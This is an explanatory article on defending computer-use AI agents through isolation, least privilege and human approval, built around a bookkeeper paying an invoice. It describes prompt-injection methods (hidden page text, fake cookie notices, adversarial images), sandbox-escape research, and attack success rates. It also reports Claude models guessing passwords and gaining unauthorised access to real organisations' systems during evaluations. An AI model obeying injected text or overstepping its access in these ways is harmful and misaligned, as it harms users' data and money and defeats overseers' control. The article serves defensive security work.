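# Isolation, least privilege and human approval for computer-use agents

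## How a computer-use agent works and how it can be hijacked

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Some agents control a whole desktop, while others, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, work only inside a web browser. People use them for office chores such as filling in forms, sorting email, copying figures from one program to another and paying bills. Because the agent uses the same windows and buttons as its user, developers don't have to build a connection to each program first.

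That convenience creates a security problem. The agent takes instructions from its user in ordinary language, but it also takes in whatever else appears on the screen, much of it written by strangers. An attacker who can put text or images there may be able to change what the agent does next. Developers train their models to resist this, lately with a good deal of success. In case the training fails, engineers also isolate the agent, restrict its permissions, or require a person to approve some of its actions.

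### From screenshot to click

A computer-use agent is built around a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. A control program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model returns an action, such as a click at a point 640 pixels across and 410 down, or text to type. The control program performs the action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches a limit on steps.

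The agent plans as it goes, and each screenshot can change its next step. This lets it handle a slow page or an unexpected dialog box, but also gives hostile content a chance to influence it at every step. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who tried to secure this loop, note that a click has no fixed meaning. A command to send an email specifies the recipient, subject and text, so another program can inspect it before it runs, whereas a click specifies only a position. The same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that position.

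### Whose authority the agent uses

The agent's clicks and keystrokes look like the user's own to the operating system and to websites, so the agent normally has all the authority of the account it runs in. It can open any file the account can open, and it can use any service the browser is logged in to without entering the password again.

Browser agents can undo some old protections, such as the same-origin policy, a rule browsers have enforced since 1995 to stop one website from reading another's data. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that in four of them, a hostile page could use the agent, which acts on the user's behalf, to read data from other sites that the page could not read itself.

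For example, a company's bookkeeper might ask an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 4,200 euros. The invoice arrived by email, with a link to a page that shows the amount and the bank details. The agent can reach the bookkeeper's mailbox, a shared folder that holds past invoices and payroll files, and the company's bank site, where the bookkeeper is already logged in. An attacker has added text to the invoice page that instructs the agent to pay a different account and send the payroll files to an outside address.

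The task needs one email, one web page and one payment, but the bookkeeper's account gives access to much more. Of the attacker's two demands, sending out the payroll files requires access unrelated to the job, while paying the wrong account uses exactly the permission the job requires. This difference matters for every defence.

### Prompt injection

The text on the invoice page is a prompt injection, which is text or images in material the agent reads that make it follow someone other than its user. The attacker does not need to find a flaw in the browser or the bank site. The model receives the user's request and the page's content in one input, and only its training enables it to tell instructions it should follow from content it should only read.

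The simplest way to hijack an agent is through the text of a page it reads. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built mock booking systems, approval workflows and moderation dashboards that agents operated by screenshot and mouse. Attackers could write in sidebars, advertisements and other places an outsider might control. Foerster and colleagues survey other studies in which researchers hid instructions in fine print or used posts on trusted platforms such as Reddit to lead the agent elsewhere.

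Attackers can use fake pop-ups to exploit an agent's routines. Almost every browsing task begins with dismissing a cookie notice, so Foerster and colleagues drew fake cookie notices inside advertising banners. An agent trying to dismiss the notice could click on the advertisement and land on a site the attacker chose. The attacker only has to mislead the agent about what is on the screen and doesn't need to give it instructions.

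An attacker can also calculate how each pixel of a banner affects a model's output, then make small changes to the image so that the model returns the coordinates the attacker wants. Foerster and colleagues built such attacks too. Images tuned against one model tend to work poorly against another, which limits the method when the attacker does not know which model the agent uses.

An attacker whose injection succeeds can use every action available to the agent. For a browser agent, these include opening web addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files, according to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The attacker can use such actions to steal passwords. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm LayerX had got a range of AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, past their guardrails. An attacker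 can also steal money. The security firm Zscaler tested 26 models against hidden instructions on malicious websites, and 4 of them made payments to accounts under the attacker's control, according to a vendor's blog post, *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (Hyrax, 2026). The campaigns that Zscaler studied targeted coding agents, but the test is otherwise close to the invoice case.

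The user may never notice the attack, because most people look only at the agent's closing message. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues generally counted an attack as successful only if that message gave no sign of it. In the bookkeeper's case, the message might be "Invoice paid", which is true but incomplete.

### Hijacked, mistaken or overreaching

An agent is compromised when an attacker wholly or partly controls its next actions. The same damage can happen without an attacker. The agent may make a mistake, such as reading 4,200 as 42,000 or picking the wrong supplier from a list of similar names. It may also overstep by doing something nobody authorised because it helps finish the job.

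Overstepping is rarer than error but well documented. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that sets out the developer's tests of the model, describes an early version that accidentally lost its login to a service during an evaluation. It tried common passwords and eventually found another way in that someone had left open. Anthropic describes such behaviour as very rare. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports a more serious case. In three cybersecurity tests, Claude models reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, without any outsider steering them.

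Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) groups error and overstepping together as model misbehaviour, treats attacks from outside as a second category, and adds a third for users who direct the agent to do harm. According to the post, better models still misbehave. They misread situations less often than weaker models and make fewer mistakes, but they are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid.

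A limit on the agent's access applies whatever the reason for the attempt. If the agent cannot open the payroll folder, it cannot take files from it, whether it tries because of an injection, a misread filename or misplaced initiative. But mistakes happen more or less at random, while an attacker looks for gaps, so a restriction that stops most mistakes may still be too weak to stop an attack.

### How often the attacks succeed

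The most direct recent comparison appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, prepared 72 scenarios in which a successful injection would have led to irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data, and ran each one 10 times. Three Claude models worked in auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's proposed actions in place of a person, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, injections succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) with OpenAI's comparable Auto-review switched on, and in 137 of 720 (19.03%) with full access and no reviewer.

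Anthropic paid for this test and published it to support a change in its own product, although the scenarios were new to Anthropic, which makes the result more credible. The attacks were tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and were not adapted to the models under test. Tuning on one Claude model should, if anything, have favoured the attacker against other Claude models, so it does not explain the gap between the two companies. But the zero result covers only prepared attacks, and an attacker who watched the newer models and adjusted might do better. Trajectory Labs also ran the coding agents through its own browser connection, which used both text and screenshots and lacked the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI has changed Auto-review since the test.

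Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The uncertainty is larger here because the attempts covered only 72 distinct scenarios. In the same evaluation, only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, which would be 2 in 2,160. Nearly all of the resistance in this test came from the models themselves, so there were almost no successful attacks left for the reviewer to catch.

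An attacker can usually try again, for example by sending another email, so a defender needs to know the success rate over many attempts as well as for one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In its May 2026 post, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with one attempt and around 5–6% of the time with a hundred adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from failures. The formula gives 9.5% for a hundred attempts at exactly 0.1%, so the measured figure is about the size one would expect. That benchmark tested agents that call tools through text. Attacks have succeeded more often against agents that work by screenshot, as VentureBeat reported of Claude Opus 4.6, but those rates have fallen quickly since The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists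 prompt injections better than rivals* described the previous version.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tool use through text | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
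| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mixed: coding, tools, screens | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mixed: coding, tools, screens | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | Anthropic |

The last two rows can be compared because they share a benchmark, but the other tests differ too much. The table does show how far a single-attempt figure can understate an agent's exposure to attack.

The formula also overestimates the chance of success over repeated attempts, because scenarios are not equally hard to attack. At 4.7% per attempt, it predicts a 99% chance of success within a hundred attempts, but the measured figure for Opus 4.5 was 63%. Some scenarios resist every attack, while others fail repeatedly. In Anthropic's desktop test of Opus 5, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of all attempts, or about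 15 out of 2,800. Every success came in the same scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. Adding probes, which check incoming content for hostile instructions, roughly halved the successes but did not eliminate them. A company's risk depends on its own scenario rather than the average, and it has no easy way to find out beforehand how vulnerable that scenario is.

These conditions favor the attacker. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely know the deployment they are targeting, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Dziemian and colleagues likewise showed their contestants the agent's whole conversation and the exact action to trigger, and they treat their results as an upper bound on what one round of attack can achieve. The results are still worrying. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against all of them, at rates between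 0.5% and 8.5%. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the contest ended, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks.

### The argument for limiting access

Anthropic's May 2026 post divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Multiplied together, the two give the expected loss. Training works on the likelihood. Limits on access work on the damage, and in particular on the blast radius, the most that an agent could do with the access it has, however improbable that is. The argument for such limits runs as follows:

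1. The model's own defences sometimes miss.
2. Attackers can retry, so a small chance of a miss becomes a larger chance of at least one success.
3. The possible damage grows with the agent's access.
4. So access that the task does not need adds to the expected loss and brings nothing in return, and the user should remove it.

The conclusion is only that an agent should not have access its task doesn't need. To pay the invoice, the agent needs the bank site but not the payroll folder, so the argument supports removing only its access to the folder. Premises 1 to 3 also give a reason to limit or monitor the access the task does need, but someone has to weigh that reason against the loss of speed and convenience.

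The obvious objection is that premise 1 is becoming outdated. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes this case. In Anthropic's browser test, professional attackers' injections were tried 10 times in each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. Attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards in 81 of the same scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it covers. If the likelihood of a successful attack is approaching zero, worrying about the damage may seem pointless.

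Models have become harder to hijack since 2025, so arguments that rely on that year's failure rates are now weak. But the zero success rate for attacks applies only to one model family, in one product, with its strongest safeguards on. Without them, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios. Other models on the market do far worse. On the mixed benchmark, attacks on two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. More capable models are also not necessarily more robust. Without safeguards, 29.7% of the browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, compared with under 1% against Claude Sonnet 5.

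Benchmarks also contain only the attacks that somebody thought to include. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (October 2026) described tests by the firm Forever Security, which placed hostile text in a kind of file that coding agents treat as legitimate guidance. OpenAI's Codex followed it in more than 90% of attempts, and a different attack on Anthropic's Claude Code worked about half the time. These are coding agents, and the two figures do not compare the products because the attacks differed. Resistance to injection is also little help when the hostile text comes from the user, because the model receives it as an ordinary instruction. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a malicious request into Claude Code, and the agent carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions.

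Even if injection were solved, Premise 1 would still hold for errors and overstepping, and the agent still wouldn't need the payroll folder to pay an invoice. When removing access has no downside, even a very small risk is reason enough to do so.

The objection is stronger for access that the task does need. A safer model can reasonably have more of this access, and companies already grant it. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. The trade may well be sound, but the added access offsets some of the safety gained. If the failure rate falls tenfold while the reachable damage grows tenfold, the expected loss stays the same and the worst case is ten times worse. The worst case matters to a small company because thousands of successful payments would not make up for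 one emptied bank account.

Engineers have three ways to limit that worst case. Isolation means running the agent in an environment with externally enforced limits on files, programs and network traffic, which can put the payroll folder out of the agent's reach. Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires, which here are to read one invoice and make one payment. Human approval makes a high-stakes action wait until a person allows it, which gives the bookkeeper a chance to check the account number before the money is sent.

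## Isolation boundaries: process sandboxes, containers, virtual machines and separate computers

An isolation boundary separates the programs and data an agent can affect from everything else on a computer or network. Vendors call many different arrangements "sandboxed", so a buyer learns little from the word alone. Three questions help to tell them apart:

1. What does the boundary stop? It might block changes to a folder, for example, but still allow the agent to read it.
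2. What enforces it? The enforcement may come from the operating system, from separate hardware, or only from the agent's own code.
3. What must the user trust for it to hold? Every boundary depends on some piece of software having no exploitable flaw, and on somebody having set it up correctly.

Some things that look like boundaries are not reliably enforced. A line in the agent's prompt telling it not to open the payroll folder is only a request, which an injection can override. A check inside the agent's own program is stronger, but an attacker who takes over the program also controls the check. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied four open-source assistants that run on the user's machine. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming messages. Operating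 systems have long kept those two jobs separate. Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent's software should treat the model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose every request needs checking.

It is harder for an outsider to judge how far to trust a sandbox, because that depends on details vendors often leave out. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has complained that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly.

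### Five kinds of boundary

In a process sandbox, the operating system starts a program with reduced permissions. The system's kernel, the core that controls files, memory and devices, then checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection. OpenAI explains that the restrictions also apply to every process the program starts, so a command cannot escape by launching another command. But the sandboxed program shares the kernel with everything else on the computer, so it may be able to escape if the kernel has an exploitable flaw.

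Sandlock (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is a process sandbox for Linux. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel, the sandbox's supervising program and the agent's software are trustworthy, and they exclude kernel flaws from its scope. In ten tests, Sandlock allowed or blocked each action as its rules required, for instance by blocking reads outside the permitted folders. The tests confirm that the rules work as written, but they were not an attempt to break the sandbox. For mutually hostile customers sharing one machine, Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead.

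A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, other processes and the network. Engineers usually build it from an image, a packaged copy of the programs it needs. Processes inside cannot see the host's files unless somebody mounts a folder, making it available in the container. The container still shares the host's kernel, and a careless setting can give it far more access than intended. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes its 2026 benchmark, in which advanced models told to break out of containers often succeeded where the configuration contained common mistakes, but none solved the hardest scenarios. Models have improved since, so a container holding a capable agent needs careful configuration and security updates applied promptly.

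gVisor, which Google developed, adds a layer to the container. It is an ordinary program that does the work of a kernel, handling requests from the contained code so that few of them reach the host's kernel directly. An attacker would generally need to get through gVisor first and then through the host. The extra layer slows some programs and stops others from working. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers when Claude runs code inside the claude.ai chat service.

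A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine and controls its access to the physical hardware. An attacker who takes complete control of the operating system inside the virtual machine still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, or in a channel such as a shared folder, to reach the host. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends virtualisation for this reason.

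A separate computer, such as a spare laptop or a rented server, shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with the user's machine. The remaining routes between them are the network and any accounts the agent can use from both. A cloud virtual machine counts as a separate computer for the user, although its provider still has to keep customers apart. Anthropic says that its security work on claude.ai was mostly about keeping customers apart, since the agent had no access to users' machines.

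| Boundary | What it stops | What enforces it | What the user must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Access to files and network addresses outside its rules | Host's kernel | Host's kernel, the launching software, the rules | About 6–30 ms to start; somebody must write the rules |
| Container | Access to host files and processes not shared with it | Host's kernel | Host's kernel, container software, configuration | About 300 ms to start; an image to maintain |
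| Container with gVisor | The same, plus most direct contact with the host's kernel | gVisor, backed by the host's kernel | gVisor, configuration | About 200 ms to start; slower, less compatible |
| Virtual machine | Access to the host's kernel, and to files not shared with it | Hypervisor | Hypervisor, shared folders and other channels | About 100 ms for a minimal one, longer for a full desktop; more memory |
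| Separate computer | Access to anything stored only on the user's machine | Separate hardware and network rules | The network, and the provider if rented | A second machine to pay for and maintain |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who tested only Sandlock and the container system Docker, on one workstation. The other figures are rough, but they suggest that a stronger boundary need not be slower to start. Wang and Zheng list Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine, at a third of Docker's start-up time.

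A coding agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so starting a new container for each one causes noticeable delays. A computer-use agent normally keeps one desktop for the whole task, so it can wait for a virtual machine to boot. Installing the user's applications there, copying in the right files and keeping everything up to date are a greater burden than the wait.

A process sandbox restricts a program and whatever it starts, but a computer-use agent that clicks on the user's desktop is operating programs that were already running. If the agent selects a file in the file manager and presses Delete, the file manager deletes it with the user's full permissions. A sandbox around the agent's own program would not stop this. The desktop and the applications on it therefore have to be inside the boundary, which usually means a container with its own desktop, a virtual machine or a separate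 computer.

### The Codex sandbox: restricting each command

Most of the detailed public documentation concerns coding agents, which act mainly by running typed commands. OpenAI's Codex runs these commands on the user's computer, in a process sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, gives the reason for each default setting.

Codex can edit files in the workspace (the project folder the user has opened) without asking permission, because approving every edit would be tedious. Configuration folders in the workspace are read-only because they can contain Codex's own settings and scripts that other programs run automatically. An agent able to edit them could loosen its own restrictions or arrange for code to run outside the sandbox.

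Reading is much less restricted. Codex can read most of what the user's account can read, because software build tools depend on files scattered across the computer, and limiting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary tasks. OpenAI accepts that this leaves sensitive files readable, including some that contain keys to online services.

Network access is off. This blocks a command from uploading what it has read, at the price of also blocking legitimate downloads.

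The last two defaults, broad read access and no network access, depend on each other. Letting a command read a secret key is tolerable if the command can't send the key out. A user who turns on the network to download one component therefore makes broad read access more dangerous. NVIDIA would go further than OpenAI. It considers network limits, blocked writes outside the workspace and protected configuration files mandatory, and it also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace.

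OpenAI gives an example of harm that its defaults would not prevent. The agent could alter a helper program stored in the workspace, and the user's editor might run the altered copy outside the sandbox the next time the user saved a file. The user might not notice the change, because version-control software often ignores the folders where such programs are kept. OpenAI therefore relies on the model's training as well as the sandbox.

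A virtual machine or container would have separated the agent from the user's tools more thoroughly. OpenAI decided against both because copying a developer's heavily customised laptop setup takes work and some jobs need tools that run on the host. An office worker's accounting package, printer and company certificates pose a similar problem.

The same sandbox can suit simpler work. OpenAI suggests that someone who wants their photographs organised could let commands read and change only the pictures folder, with the network off. An injected instruction then couldn't make those commands upload the pictures, or read or change files outside the folder, such as tax records. It could still ruin the pictures, because organising them requires permission to change them.

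### Claude Code and the fall in permission prompts

Claude Code originally allowed reads but asked the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users soon stopped paying close attention to the prompts, so Anthropic added a process sandbox. It uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and bubblewrap on Linux. The defaults resemble those of Codex. Commands can read files and write within the workspace, but they can't make network connections. Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84%.

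A user who previously saw 100 prompts would now see 16, a fall of 84%. Anthropic took the figure from its own data and does not state in its post how many users it covers or how it compared their sessions. The size of the fall is plausible, because most of a coding agent's actions stay within the project. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions (92.8%) stayed in the sandbox. The two percentages measure different things, and OpenAI's depends on the work and the settings, according to the paper.

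The 84% figure measures the reduction in prompts, which doesn't establish that the agent is safer, since removing every prompt would give a 100% reduction. Fewer prompts are an improvement only if the sandbox makes the missing ones unnecessary, and that depends on how well the sandbox contains the agent. The figure also can't be applied to computer-use agents. Editing a file in a workspace is easy to contain and usually easy to reverse, but much of the bookkeeper's task takes place on a bank's website, where a local sandbox can't control what a click does.

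According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools, add-on tool servers and event-triggered scripts still run directly on the host. For unattended work with permission prompts switched off, Anthropic tells users to run the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. Shell commands can also run outside the built-in sandbox, because an external process determines whether to apply it to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can cause that process to run a command unrestricted.

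A boundary can also fail if the agent acts before it takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws to Anthropic in which Claude Code acted on material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic changed the program to wait for the user's answer before processing those files.

A sandbox can also be missing without anyone noticing. GitLab, a software development platform, uses Anthropic's runtime to confine its agents. If the runtime lacks the privileges to create the sandbox, the job by default runs without it and a warning appears in the log. GitLab has since added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. Administrators who rely on a sandbox should choose that behaviour where they can, then test the sandbox by trying something it should block.

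### Cowork: code in a virtual machine, the agent outside

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, so its typical user is more like a bookkeeper than a programmer. Anthropic did not expect these users to judge whether a typed command was safe, so it wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgement. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, including the agent loop, the program that controls the agent. On the user's disk, the agent could see only the folder the user chose to share and Claude's own settings folder. Passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. Nothing on the host had the authority to grant an exception, so an injection could not obtain one.

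Under this design, Cowork stopped working altogether whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude could not help diagnose the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the host now also reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local plug-ins. Shell commands and code that Claude writes still run in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine is unavailable, the file and web tools keep working.

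An agent can now reach a connected folder through code in the virtual machine or through file tools that run on the host. The code can reach only what the hypervisor makes available to it. Permission checks in the Cowork application restrict the file tools to folders the user has connected. If those checks contain a flaw, a compromised agent might reach the user's other files without escaping from the virtual machine. Such checks are easy to get slightly wrong. For example, Anthropic mentions that a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it, so the software must find out where the link leads before deciding whether to allow access.

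Anthropic considers the security impact of the move minimal because the virtual machine still controls the code the agent runs. That argument is reasonable for code, which is the hardest thing to vet in advance, but weaker for the file tools. In Anthropic's experience, established hypervisors and sandboxing tools held up while software it had written around them failed, and the new design relies more on software Anthropic wrote. Cowork's computer use, in which Claude clicks on the user's actual desktop, also takes place outside the virtual machine.

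*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that leave a coding agent on the host and send its commands to a sandbox. Willison argues that this stops the agent from modifying itself or its immediate surroundings and makes the boundary easier to audit. But in his main demonstration he also switches off the agent's built-in tools, so that file operations go through the sandbox too. The sandbox contains only the folders the user has mounted, and by default it has no network access. The most important factor is therefore whether all of the agent's tools go through the boundary, and in Cowork the file tools do not.

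A company's security software on the host cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so the virtual machine hides a compromised agent from that software as well as confining it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Disposable environments and rollback

A disposable environment lasts for one task or session, and the system then deletes it, along with anything an attacker planted there. Claude.ai runs code this way, with a new set of files for each session. Frequent deletion also limits what an attacker can find. NVIDIA recommends managing the lifetime of sandboxes because old ones accumulate code, confidential material and secrets.

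A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment's state, and restoring it is called rollback. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* promotes snapshots mainly as a way to resume an agent's work quickly. Snapshots can also be used to repair damage if somebody notices it and has a snapshot from before it happened. Restoring a snapshot taken after an attack also restores the attacker's changes.

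Sandlock offers a finer kind of rollback, called copy-on-write. While a program runs, its changes go into a separate layer and the original files stay as they were. When it finishes, the user can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. If an injected command deletes 500 invoices, the originals survive until someone applies the deletion. The protection then depends on that person noticing the unexpected deletions first, which is easy when the job was to add one file and much harder when it was to tidy the folder.

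Rollback cannot reverse effects outside the environment, so restoring a virtual machine to an earlier state does not recall an email or return a payment. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock captures changes to files but not effects on the network, and they suggest holding outgoing requests until the user accepts the work. This might suit a program that sends one report at the end, but a computer-use agent could hardly work this way because it has to load each page before choosing its next click.

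Deleting the environment also deletes the work, so people copy out the files they need. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security reproduced boundary failures across four coding agents. In almost every case, trusted software outside the sandbox had acted on something the agent wrote. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that three vendors had issued patches, while Google had downgraded its two cases.

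Office files carry the same risk. A spreadsheet can contain a macro, a small program that may run when someone opens the file outside the virtual machine. A spreadsheet can also do harm without any code, and scanning it for malicious code would then find nothing. For example, if a compromised agent changes a supplier's account number in the payments spreadsheet, the bookkeeper may copy the file out, delete the virtual machine and send next month's payment to the attacker.

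Some of the data that persists between sessions is there for the agent to read. Anthropic warns that an injection stored in an agent's memory, or in a folder it opens every time, returns with each new session. Replacing the virtual machine does not help if the new one loads the same memory or folder. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users that after an unattended run they should review the locations they left writable. It takes less work to decide beforehand which few files will leave the environment and check only those.

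### An injected command to delete the bookkeeper's files

Suppose the hidden text on the supplier's invoice page is now an instruction to delete every file the agent can find, and the agent obeys. If the agent is working on the bookkeeper's own desktop, it can open the file manager, delete all the past invoices and payroll files, and empty the recycle bin. A process sandbox around the agent's program would not prevent this, because the file manager runs outside the sandbox.

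If the agent has its own desktop in a virtual machine, with nothing shared, the same clicks destroy only what is on that machine. The bookkeeper can then delete the virtual machine and start another.

However, the task may need some real files, such as past invoices to check the new one against. The bookkeeper can mount the folder that holds them as read-only, so that the deletion fails. The payroll files are safe only if they are outside that folder, and in the original example they were in it. Moving them to a separate folder would take a few minutes and would help more than a stronger hypervisor. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly recommends separate environments for work that must not share data.

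Read-only access is too strict if the agent also has to file the new invoice. Cowork offers an intermediate setting that allows reading and writing but not deletion. That would block the injected command, but an attacker could instead tell the agent to overwrite the files, which would also destroy their contents. A safer arrangement gives the agent read-only access to the old invoices and a second, empty folder for new ones. The agent could then harm the bookkeeper's files only by putting something bad in the new folder, which is small enough to check.

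All of this assumes that the agent can reach the files only through the computer's own storage. If the shared folder is also available through a website, and the browser in the virtual machine is logged in there, the agent can use the site to delete the originals on the company's server. The read-only mount doesn't prevent this, because the deletion doesn't go through it.

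## Logged-in accounts and secrets that isolation does not protect

Even a flawless virtual machine protects only what is outside it. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has one to itself, with no shared folders and a browser logged in to the company's mailbox and bank. A compromised agent can't access the files on the bookkeeper's computer, but it can read the mail, send messages in the bookkeeper's name and order a transfer. The mailbox and bank account are on other companies' servers, which the virtual machine has to let the agent reach so it can do its task.

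After a login, the website sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request to that site. The site treats any request with the cookie as coming from the account holder. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (August 2026) notes that the cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. In the bookkeeper's case, the cookie is inside the virtual machine with the agent.

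### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

This problem is older than AI agents. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. On Unix, a program opens a file by naming it, without presenting a credential, and the system checks the permissions of the account the program runs in. A logged-in browser works in much the same way. When the agent clicks "Pay", the browser attaches the cookie whatever the payment is for.

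Ambient authority makes it easier to trick a program into misusing its permissions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example, a lightly altered account of events at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One of them named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

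Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. Miller and colleagues stress that the compiler was authorised to write to its directory but used that authority for the wrong purpose. On the invoice page, the attacker supplies an account number, just as the Tymshare user supplied a filename. The bookkeeper's login supplies the authority to pay that account.

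Hardy considers having the compiler check filenames but rejects the idea, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and some users might have had good reason to write to that directory. He prefers a capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would have had none for the billing file. The bookkeeper's equivalent would be permission to pay one registered supplier, but a bank website with a single login for everything cannot issue it.

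Hardy's compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for an operation. Even if an agent can, an attacker can get it to choose the wrong one. Capabilities therefore help only if the agent has just the ones its task needs, or if software outside the model controls when it can use each one.

### Running on the user's own desktop

An agent that runs on the user's own desktop inherits access to the most accounts and secrets. In Claude Cowork, Claude clicks on the screen when it has no direct connection to the service it needs and the browser isn't suitable. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Claude works in the user's own apps and logged-in accounts, and its screenshots can include anything visible on the screen.

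Claude asks before using each app. Anthropic blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, and the user can block others. Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, but it tells users not to rely on this training and advises them not to manage financial accounts through computer use. A bookkeeper who followed that advice would pay the invoice another way.

OpenAI's Codex can operate apps on a Mac and, since 29 May 2026, on Windows (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Computer Use on Windows*). OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that on a Mac, Codex can see and use only the apps the user allows. It cannot operate itself or terminal apps, because that could bypass its security rules. But in an allowed browser, it can use any page where the user is signed in, and OpenAI advises users to sign in beforehand so that tasks run more smoothly.

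Per-app permissions are too coarse to protect accounts. A bookkeeper who lets an agent use the browser also gives it access to the mailbox, the bank and every other site the browser is logged in to. An action in an allowed app can also affect one that isn't allowed. Anthropic warns that a link Claude clicks in an email app may open in Chrome even if the user has not let Claude use Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. If opening the link is enough to trigger an action on a site where Chrome is logged in, that action goes ahead.

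Using a separate browser is an easy way to keep an agent away from the user's existing logins. According to OpenAI, the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app keeps its own cookies, while the company's Chrome extension uses the user's existing logins and open tabs. ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when a task could use an existing login. Before agreeing, the user should consider which other accounts Chrome is logged in to.

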